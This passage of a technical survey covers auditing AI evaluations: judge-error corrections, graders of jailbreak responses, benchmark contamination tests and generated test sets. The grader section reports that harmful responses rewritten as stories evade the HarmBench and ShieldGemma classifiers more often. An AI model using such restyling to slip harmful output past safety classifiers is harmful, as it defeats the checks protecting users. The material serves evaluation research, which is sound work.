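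The same thing can happen with larger judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. A shared correction widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded any lead for Gemma 3.

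The correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was a warning sign. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags clean and faulty responses equally often. It was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model and the difference between models, with an interval for both. If the number is low or differs clearly between models, the right response is to make a weaker claim, because no correction fully solved the problem here.

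One reason for unequal errors is that a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would also have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A company that uses its own judge to grade both its own models and its competitors' should therefore measure the judge's errors on both.

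### Carrying over the uncertainty of the hand labels

Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of hand-labelled responses, so the corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. Let o be the observed rate among n judged responses, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of hallucinated and clean responses in the hand-labelled sample. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

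√(o(1 − o)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the 5.9% example, suppose the judge scored 1,000 responses and people labelled 100 hallucinated and 100 clean ones. The standard error is 2.7 points, so the 95% interval is 5.9% plus or minus 5.2 points, or 0.7% to 11.1%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 100 clean responses. Having the judge score a million more responses would only narrow the margin to 4.7 points.

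Using human labels alone may be better than using the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and found hallucinations in 5.9%, the margin of error would be about 3.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences and found that none would have improved on using the same number of human labels directly. Judges are more useful when errors are common and the judge is accurate. If the true rate is 50% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the correction needs only about a quarter as many hand labels as human labelling alone, provided that the judge scores a very large number of responses.

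Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the hand-labelled ones).

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge was strongly biased, while PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points. PPI++ also needs the hand-labelled sample to be drawn at random from the responses being evaluated. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the share of hallucinations in the hand-labelled sample differs from that in the responses being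 evaluated, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

To calculate an interval for the difference between two models, Fiedler resamples the questions and the hand-labelled responses many times, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

### Graders of harmful responses

In a test of resistance to attack, the scorer decides whether the attacker got what they wanted. Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that an answer is only harmful if it is also usable. Their grader, StrongREJECT, has a language model record whether the response is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

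score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Rambling nonsense that contains no refusal scores 0, whereas a program that searches for phrases of refusal would count it as a complete success.

Five people rated each of 1,361 responses on the same scale, and the researchers took the median rating as the standard. On average, the search for refusals overstated harm by 0.484, almost half the scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. StrongREJECT's ranking of attack methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking, but the refusal search's ranking had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to rate the less useful methods higher. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that methods that stop a model from refusing also tend to make its answers worse.

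StrongREJECT's developers were testing their own grader, but the HarmBench classifier, from another group, did nearly as well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found StrongREJECT among the best of six graders that all ran on the same language model. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller criteria. Graders that used a single overall verdict did worse.

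A grader with little average bias can still be wrong about particular kinds of response. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. A person who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time. But when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard's hardly changed. With 50 harmful responses, WildGuard's increase from one miss to six could be chance, but HarmBench's increase from six to 18 is too large for that.

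HarmBench's false alarms also fell, from 22% to 14%. If 40% of a model's responses are harmful, HarmBench would report a harmful rate of 0.4 × 88% + 0.6 × 22%, or 48%, in the original style and 34% in the story style. A model that tends to write in the story style would therefore look much safer than an equally harmful one that writes plainly. To check for this, an auditor can include each model's usual style in the hand-labelled sample, or restyle some responses and see whether the verdicts change.

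Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough to fix such errors. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from how they had learned it.

### When people are the weaker standard

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. That is roughly fair for short factual answers, although the best judges are now close to the limit of what such labels can measure. On Valjakka and colleagues' answers, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the main annotator almost as well, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.78, on answers from two of the three models. A judge's measured accuracy can also depend on whose labels it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal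 Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%, although the two had labelled different claims.

People do much worse when checking a claim means reading several research papers. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Four fifths of the test claims contained a deliberate error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%, if the scoring treated all kinds of rejection alike.

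The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents, and after four rounds their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. The answers were known in advance, so the gain in accuracy was real, though returning to the same claims several times may also have helped.

If annotators miss errors that the judge finds, the correction makes a good estimate worse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, a perfect judge flags exactly those, and annotators notice only 240 of them. The other 60 count as the judge's false alarms, so its specificity appears to be 700/760, or 0.92. The corrected rate is then (0.30 + 0.92 − 1)/0.92, or 24%, which is the annotators' rate, not the true 30%. For difficult material, an auditor should therefore hide some items with known answers among the items annotators label, as Huang and colleagues did, and report how many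 they get right before using their labels to correct a judge.

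## Testing for contamination

A benchmark with sound items, a correct key and a reliable scorer can still overrate a model that trained on it. For each model, the auditor has to find out whether the training data included test items and how much this changed the score. As Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale*, evidence that a model trained on an item doesn't establish that its score changed, because training on an item can leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

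### Four kinds of exposure

The most obvious kind of contamination is exposure to the exact item with its answer, such as POPE's question about the chair and the "no" from the key. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including copied benchmark files, blog posts that work through the solutions, and deliberate training on the test. A model may instead see a paraphrase or translation of the item, or only the source material, which for POPE means COCO's photographs and captions. Developers may also train it on many other questions in the test's format, such as the 160,000 yes-or-no questions on COCO images described in the first section.

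The table gives the effect we would expect from each.

| The model trained on | Hallucination score | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item and answer | Fewer errors on these items, little change elsewhere | Often looks less robust, because mainly the score on the ordinary inputs rises |
| A paraphrase or translation | Fewer errors on these items, however the tester words them | Looks more robust, because both scores rise |
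| The source material | Fewer errors about these pictures or documents | Loses more when the tester switches to other pictures or documents |
| Many items in the same format | Fewer errors on the whole test, including new items | Looks robust to the alterations it has practised |

The top right cell is the least intuitive, but good evidence supports it. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar's own questions about images. They also altered the pictures with an image generator so that a different option became correct. Before this training, the model scored 37.8% on the original pictures and 69.3% on the altered ones, which were easier. After three passes over the test, it scored 54.3% on the originals and 38.2% on the altered ones. Anyone who took the altered pictures for a robustness test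 would conclude that the model was fragile, when it had mostly memorised answers that no longer applied.

To test for contamination from source material, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, trained LLaVA with and without COCO's training captions. They then asked both versions to fill in missing words in captions from COCO's separate validation set. The version trained on COCO got about 38% right, and the other got 32.5%. When the researchers reworded the captions by translating them into Chinese and back, the lead shrank from 5.6 points to 3.0. A good POPE score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with COCO, even if the model has never seen a POPE question.

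Training on problems in a benchmark's format can raise a model's score about as much as training on the test problems themselves. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems. Its accuracy was 66.0% before training, and afterwards it was 87.9% on the half it had trained on and 87.3% on the other half. Some of this gain may be real learning, because Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions used in training, and a better teacher model produced larger gains. Accuracy didn't improve on a second set of mystery problems, but Olmo 3 was already near chance on those, so this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow.

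Keeping a test private therefore offers limited protection. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that it prevents only direct exposure, in which they include paraphrases of the items. Even that protection can fail, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted items can still reach a model indirectly, for example when it trains on another model's outputs. Angulo and colleagues also count it as contamination when a model finds answers during the test by searching the web or the files it works with. Checking the training data can't reveal this, so for a model with tools, the auditor has to read the records of each run.

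### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. GPT-3's developers searched for shared runs of 13 words and GPT-4's for shared runs of 50 characters. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but the overlap may be harmless. For example, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages will match any training set that includes Wikipedia. The absence of a match rules out only verbatim copies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on reworded duplicates they had already found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

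Outsiders can't search most training sets, so some benchmark makers add a marker, a long random string, to every file. Developers can use the marker to filter the files out, and auditors can ask a model to complete it. A model has practically no chance of guessing 32 random characters, so a correct completion shows that it trained on text containing the marker, though that text may have been a web page about the benchmark that included none of its items. A failure to complete the marker shows very little, because people often copy questions without it, and a model may not memorise a string it has seen only a few times.

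### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to text. If the order of the items in a benchmark file is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model trained without the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other, so a higher probability is evidence that the model has memorised the file.

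The auditor joins the items into one long text, calculates its probability under the model, and repeats this for m random orders. If h of these are more probable than the published order, then

p = (h + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, none of them more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. This means that a model that had never seen the file would produce such a result only 1% of the time. But reaching a much smaller p would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into r sections and shuffle within each. For section i, let sᵢ be the log-probability of the published order minus the average over the shuffles. If s̄ is the average of these differences and d their standard deviation, a t-test uses

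t = s̄ / (d/√r).

The researchers tried the contamination test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia and ten test sets. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, appeared ten times in the training data, and the test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The three sets that appeared only once gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed them. It became reliable at about four copies.

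A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its published order, provided the order was arbitrary. If the file groups POPE's six questions about each photograph, for example, a model may assign that order a higher probability just because it keeps related questions together. A negative result rules out training on many verbatim copies, but not on a single copy, a shuffled copy or a paraphrase. Neither result shows how much contamination changed the score.

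Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in four public models. Their lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a science test, and they made about 30 comparisons, which gives roughly a 3% chance of at least one value that low by luck. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied their test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it checked except the base version of Gemma. Because the same files didn't trigger the test with base Gemma, it is less likely that something odd about the files caused the positive results.

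The order test is of little use for the leading commercial models because their providers reveal few or no probabilities, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells*. It also works poorly on vision-language models. Park and colleagues tried it and seven other existing methods on models they had contaminated themselves, and none worked with every training method.

### Membership inference

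Membership inference is a way to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the methods barely beat guessing in most settings. A model typically processes each text in a huge training set only once or a few times, which leaves little trace. Unseen text can also be hard to distinguish from training text, since a new article may share many phrases with old ones.

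A stronger attack trains many comparison models to learn how probable a text is under models that have seen it and models that haven't. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this for models with up to a billion parameters. The attack beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, write that apparent successes usually come from flawed set-ups. For example, if all the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones, a method can succeed by telling old texts from new ones.

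Puerto and colleagues find that the method does work when an auditor combines many documents. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC for a single item is 0.55, then the AUROC for the average of 100 independent items is about 0.90, and for 1,000 items it is almost 1. But averaging magnifies any other difference between the two groups just as much.

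An auditor who tests a model for contamination should also run the detector on a model that can't have been trained on the test. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), several medical models showed signs of contamination on SLAKE-En, a set of questions about medical images. But so did BLIP-2, an older general model that can't plausibly have trained on it, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. A positive result for a single item means very little. A positive result for a whole benchmark is worth taking seriously if an unexposed model tests negative. A negative result, for an item or a whole benchmark, is weak evidence that there was no contamination.

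### Comparison with a fresh matched set

The last test needs only the models' answers. The auditor writes new items that resemble the old ones and compares the models' scores on the two sets. A lower score on the new items could mean that the old ones were contaminated or that the new ones are harder, so the auditor also needs to test a model that can't have seen the old items.

Suppose model A drops from 90% to 80%. Model B, whose training ended before the old test appeared, drops from 70% to 64%. Contamination can't explain B's drop, so six points may be added difficulty. That leaves

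(90 − 80) − (70 − 64) = 4 points

to explain. This difference of differences assumes that the added difficulty costs both models the same number of points. Other assumptions fit B's results equally well:

| Assumption about the added difficulty | Expected drop for A | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Both models lose the same number of points | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Both lose the same share of their correct answers | 7.7 | 2.3 |
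| The odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| The number of errors grows by the same factor | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The assumption matters less if B's original score is close to A's, but such a B is hard to find because models that predate a test are usually weaker. If B solves almost nothing on either set, its score can barely drop, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the new items are no harder. The comparison can also hide contamination in A if some new questions concern events after B's training ended, because B then loses points for lack of knowledge.

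The four-point difference is also noisy because it combines four separate scores. With 1,000 items in each set, its standard error is about 2.6 points if the errors are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A difference of this size would need about 1,700 items per set to reach the usual threshold for significance.

A clear excess drop shows that something specific to the old items was helping A, but not whether A had seen the items themselves or close paraphrases. Without such a drop, the model may never have seen the old test, may have seen it but been able to solve the problems anyway, or may have practised the format, which raises both scores. The Olmo 3 model that trained on half of MuSR would pass this test with a drop of 0.6 points, although both its scores had risen by more than 21 points.

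The classic example is GSM1k. To build it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept 1,205 of them. They matched the two sets on estimated number of steps and answer size. People asked to pick the new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Under time pressure, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

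The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new test. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and its developers are unlikely to have filtered the training data for that model alone. Even models with large drops could do some of the maths, as Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

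GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B were the unexposed models, and they scored about the same on both sets. But models that old solve very few problems of this kind, so their scores are weak evidence about difficulty, and the results from people are better evidence.

### Current models

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can reliably measure contamination in them. Lau and colleagues came closest with a method that needs only the model's output. They ask a model to continue a document, with and without other documents from the same dataset in the prompt. The extra documents tend to help the model continue unfamiliar text and to interfere with its continuation of memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated datasets the models had seen in training from those they had not with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the unseen datasets were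 also newer.

The method then failed on the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. The scores for Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't clearly distinguish datasets the models had probably seen from ones published in 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models, but this doesn't rule out contamination. The method counts how often the extra documents change a prediction, and a model that already predicts the text almost perfectly has few predictions left to change.

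The evidence is much better for Olmo 3, because its developers published the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the data from its first training stage and all the data from later stages. They looked for semantic duplicates, which share a test item's underlying problem but not its wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. They also found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Olmo's developers have since fixed this mistake.

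The 76% may overstate contamination. A language model judged up to 100 candidate matches per problem, and if it wrongly accepted 1.4% of them, 76% of the problems would have at least one false match. The model's first pass wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample, and a second pass removed an unknown number of these. False matches can't explain the whole result, because the closest match was a duplicate for 28% of the problems. It's also debatable whether all duplicates should count as contamination, because one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and a programmer who has practised this before isn't cheating.

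To measure the effect, the researchers added reworded MuSR problems to the training data of three small models, at a rate of four versions of each problem per 10,000 examples. Accuracy on MuSR problems without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than in models trained on clean data. This shows that even a small share of duplicates can raise scores, but it doesn't estimate how inflated Olmo 3's scores are. The rate came from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many duplicates, while the searched data contained no duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also came from the version trained on clean data getting worse during training.

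### Whether rewriting the items helps

If a model has memorised a test, rewording the questions seems an obvious remedy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting on ten models and five benchmarks. They began with models that had passed three contamination checks and then trained them on the original tests. They use two measures:

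fidelity = share of questions that the clean model gets right in both versions or wrong in both

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the model's mark stays the same after it trains on the original test.

The results for TruthfulQA are typical. Light exposure means one pass over the test, mixed with 20,000 other examples, and heavy exposure means three passes over the test alone.

| Rewriting | Fidelity | Resistance, light | Resistance, heavy |
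|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.687 |
| Synonyms | 0.922 | 0.794 | 0.680 |
| Into Chinese and back | 0.884 | 0.806 | 0.704 |
| Into Chinese | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.691 |
| Six changes combined | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.725 |

Substituting synonyms did not increase resistance. Combining six changes raised it by only four points and changed the clean model's mark on more than a quarter of the questions. One such rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the official answer wrong. No method that keeps a question's meaning was significantly better than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. New questions written by a language model on the same topics had higher resistance, but fidelity fell to between 0.66 and 0.77.

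Resistance also falls when a model starts getting questions wrong, and training on any data changes some answers, so resistance doesn't measure inflation directly. A comparison model trained only on the 20,000 other examples would show how much of the loss comes from training on the test questions. Song and colleagues' results are easier to interpret. When they trained LLaVA on test questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, its score rose by nine points on average. After they shuffled the answer options, about six of those points remained.

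Other experiments seem to disagree about whether rewording test questions removes the gains from contamination. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, but fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Singh trained two larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on tasks with four options, where the right one depended only on an arbitrary link between a code and an option. Learning these links raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by nearly as much, 3.2 to 10.3 points, on paraphrases.

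The difference probably comes from what the models had to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were too small to do the maths, so they could only reproduce a long memorised solution, which they failed to do when the wording changed. Singh's models needed to recall only one fact, and the code that pointed to it apparently stayed the same in every version.

Most factual hallucination tests are closer to Singh's case. If a model has learned from a leaked copy of AA-Omniscience that the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, it can give that answer even if the auditor rewords the question. The model no longer hallucinates about coal coke, but the question is no longer a fair sample of what it knows. Similarly, rewording POPE's question about a chair doesn't change the photograph, which still has no chair in it. To find out whether the score carries over to new items, the auditor has to ask about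 different facts or change the picture, as Park and colleagues did.

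## Generating new test items instead of reusing old ones

Testing a model on different facts or pictures requires new items, which are expensive to write by hand. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts, cost over $120,000 according to Sun and colleagues, or about $270 per question. Many researchers have therefore turned to dynamic benchmarks, in which a program generates new items or a team replaces old ones over time.

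A model may score lower on new items because the questions are harder or the answer key is wrong, rather than because of contamination. ODE, which generates tests for object hallucination, shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart.

### How ODE turns two objects into a test

In *ODE*, Tu, Hu and Sang (2024) aimed for open-set evaluation, in which neither the items nor the combinations of content have to come from a fixed dataset. They start from a graph whose nodes are objects, such as a dog, with attributes such as "black" or "running". An edge connects two objects that occur together in existing data, and its weight c(i, j) is the number of times objects i and j do so. The objects all come from AMBER's list of 337, so the method can only produce new combinations of these objects.

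Four rules select the pairs:

standard: the pairs with the highest c(i, j)

long-tail: pairs with ε < c(i, j) < δ, where ε and δ are a lower and an upper bound

random: any pair, all equally likely

fictional: pairs with c(i, j) = 0.

There are 56,616 possible pairs of 337 objects, and the two objects in most pairs probably never occur together in the data. The random and fictional rules therefore tend to select the same kind of pair.

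Suppose the standard rule selects a dog and a frisbee. The program adds attributes, which are common ones for standard and long-tail pairs and random ones for the rest, and asks an image generator for "a picture of a black running dog and a yellow frisbee". The generator draws several versions from different random seeds. An object detector then looks for the dog and the frisbee, and the program discards any image in which the detector's confidence in them is below 0.65. Templates supply the questions for the images that remain:

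- "Please describe this image."
- "Is there a dog in the image?" (yes)
- "Is the dog black in the image?" (yes)
- "Does the dog run in the picture?" (yes)
- "Is there one frisbee in the picture?" (yes)
- "Is there a person in the image?" (no)

For the last kind of question, the program picks an object that is supposed to be absent but often occurs with the ones in the picture. An image generator trained on similar photographs may add that object without being asked. The filter, as Tu and colleagues describe it, checks that the requested objects are present but doesn't check that the others are absent. If the generator adds a person throwing the frisbee, a model that truthfully answers "yes" when asked whether the picture contains a person is marked as hallucinating.

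### Higher hallucination rates on the new images

The published test set has 808 images and 8,786 test pairs. Tu and colleagues ran eight models on it and give AMBER results for five. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results. CHAIR is again the share of mentioned objects that aren't on the picture's list.

| Test | CHAIR | Listed objects that captions mention | Correct answers about absent objects | Correct answers to all "Is there a...?" questions |
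|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 7.7% | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| ODE, standard | 38.9% | 77.7% | 55.4% | 69.5% |
| ODE, long-tail | 44.5% | 71.3% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| ODE, random | 45.2% | 57.7% | 69.6% | 74.7% |
| ODE, fictional | 48.0% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 72.5% |

All five models had CHAIR hallucination rates 27 to 48 percentage points higher on ODE's standard pairs than on AMBER. Tu and colleagues take this increase as a sign of possible contamination and argue that static benchmarks can overestimate models' performance because of data leakage and overfitting.

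The yes-or-no questions give them less support. The share of correct answers about absent objects fell from 96.9% to 48.0% for MiniGPT-4, but it hardly changed for mPLUG-Owl (15.0% to 13.4%) and rose for CogVLM (20.9% to 26.2%). LLaVA-1.5 also did better on random and fictional pairs than on standard ones, although a model that relies on memorised combinations should do worse on the random and fictional pairs.

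Much of the rise in CHAIR probably comes from shorter object lists. Each rule has 202 images, and all 32 published figures for the share of listed objects mentioned (eight models, four rules) are multiples of 1/404, allowing for rounding, as expected if every image had exactly two objects on its list. The list seems to contain only the two objects in the prompt, although Tu and colleagues write that it includes all objects in the image. If a caption correctly mentions a dog, a frisbee, grass and a tree, and the scorer recognises all four words but only two are on the list, CHAIR is 2/4, or 50%, without any hallucination.

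The models' release dates are also evidence against contamination. MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA-1.5 all came out before AMBER, which appeared in November 2023. Unless Tu and colleagues used later checkpoints, these models could not have trained on AMBER's questions, yet their CHAIR scores rose by 31.5, 26.9 and 31.2 points. They may have trained on some of AMBER's photographs, but isolating that effect with a fresh-set comparison would require models that hadn't.

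### Two image generators, two rankings

Tu and colleagues argue for synthetic images mainly by comparing how models perform on COCO photographs from POPE, recent photographs from the internet, and ODE's synthetic images, with the three sets roughly matched in content. Models did best on the COCO photographs and about equally well on the other two. The researchers also made synthetic counterparts of 1,004 natural images. When they plotted features of both groups from CLIP, an image-recognition model, in two dimensions, the groups largely overlapped.

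The result for COCO fits the earlier evidence that models benefit from familiar source material, although COCO's photographs may also be easier. The similar scores on internet and synthetic images are good evidence that the synthetic images are usable, but only for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used in that comparison. The main results match those Tu and colleagues list for another generator, FLUX.1-dev. They report accuracy on "Is there a...?" questions about long-tail pairs for both generators.

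| Model | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 51.5% | 72.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.3% | 94.3% |
| CogVLM | 41.4% | 92.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 38.1% | 66.1% |

(The paper's comparison of the two generators gives 67.1% for MiniGPT-4 with FLUX.1-dev, but that row repeats its results for fictional pairs. The 63.4% comes from the full results.)

MiniGPT-4 drops from first to fourth place, and the rank correlation between the columns is only 0.1. Tu and colleagues attribute the differences to varying comprehension of concepts. But if changing the image generator can raise a model's accuracy by 43 points, the score is weak evidence about the model until someone explains the change.

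The mix of questions explains a small part of the gap. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about two thirds of the FLUX.1-dev questions concerned absent objects, compared with only 41% of the Stable Diffusion ones. With the FLUX.1-dev mix, LLaVA-1.5's 94.3% on Stable Diffusion images would be about 91%, which still leaves a gap of 40 points. The images could account for the rest, but so could a different choice of pairs or absent objects. Running both generators on the same pairs with the same questions would help separate these explanations, and people could check whether the "absent" objects really are absent.

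### What fine-tuning on ODE data shows

Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the ODE samples it had got wrong, then tested it on AMBER. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while the captions still mentioned about half of the listed objects. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on synthetic images can reduce hallucinations on photographs, though caption lengths would help rule out the possibility that the model simply wrote shorter captions.

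The yes-or-no results look better still. Recall, the share of questions with the answer "no" that the model gets right, rose from 71.0% to 96.0% for objects and from 50.7% to 90.7% for attributes. But F1 for attributes rose only from 64.8 to 68.0. Solving the F1 formula for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1),

so the share of the model's "no" answers that were correct fell from 89.8% to about 54%. About half of AMBER's attribute questions have the answer "no". The fine-tuned model must therefore have answered "no" to about 83% of them, up from 28%, and its accuracy must have fallen from 72.5% to about 57%.

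The model had apparently learned to say "no". AMBER's object questions can't reveal this bias because the correct answer to all of them is "no", as the identical accuracy and recall figures show. The captions did improve, but that doesn't establish that ODE's scores measure hallucination, since a flawed test can still provide useful training data.

### Replacing items on a schedule

A simpler design is to collect material that appeared after the models' training ended. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* lists LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and FutureX among the benchmarks that build questions from new web data every week or month. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that LiveBench also keeps its newest questions private.

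Recent material isn't always new, however. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, warn that competitions are likely to reuse old problems. They propose six criteria for dynamic benchmarks: correct answers, low cost per item, little overlap between versions, stable difficulty, variety, and a generation process that people can follow. For difficulty, they calculate

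Var(Ψ(Dₜ)),

where Dₜ is version t of the test and Ψ is some measure of its difficulty. The variance should be low, but they rate LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as offering no control over it.

If a hallucination test provides no documents or web access, the model won't have the answer to a question about an event after its training ended, and it should say so. Such questions test whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. Questions about older facts are needed to measure how often it misstates what it learned in training.

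### People writing against current models

In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues asked people to write examples that a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. Other people then checked the examples that fooled the model. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of all examples on the first four tasks, which included answering questions about a passage and detecting hate speech.

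These percentages depend on the writers as well as the model, because a more skilled writer fools the same model more often. The examples also target the weaknesses of the model they were written against. If a test keeps only the examples that fooled model A, then A scores zero by construction, and a similar model B scores higher because it has different weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues suggest writing examples against several models at once, and testing on the newest examples, every earlier round, and good static tests.

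The human check removes many of the wrong labels that a failure screen would otherwise collect, but it adds to the cost. Examples for one such dataset cost about $1.00 each, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for checked examples in two ordinary datasets, and Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise as models improve. The method is harder to apply to long answers, because the writer may not be able to tell whether the model invented something. The method is better at finding weaknesses than at estimating how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

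### Factual questions from Wikipedia

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates factual questions in bulk. For one of its tests, a program sorts 44,754 good Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. It draws 500 pages from each level and one section from each page. Llama-3.1-70B writes a question about the section and then, in a separate step, the answer. The program drops questions with answers of more than ten words.

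A second test asks about things that don't exist, such as "Penapis lusitanica", a made-up animal. Some of the names combine parts of real ones, and language models invent the others. The program looks the names up in databases or searches the web for them. The table shows results from both tests.

| Model | Declines real questions | Wrong, of real questions answered | Treats invented things as real |
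|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 6.9% |
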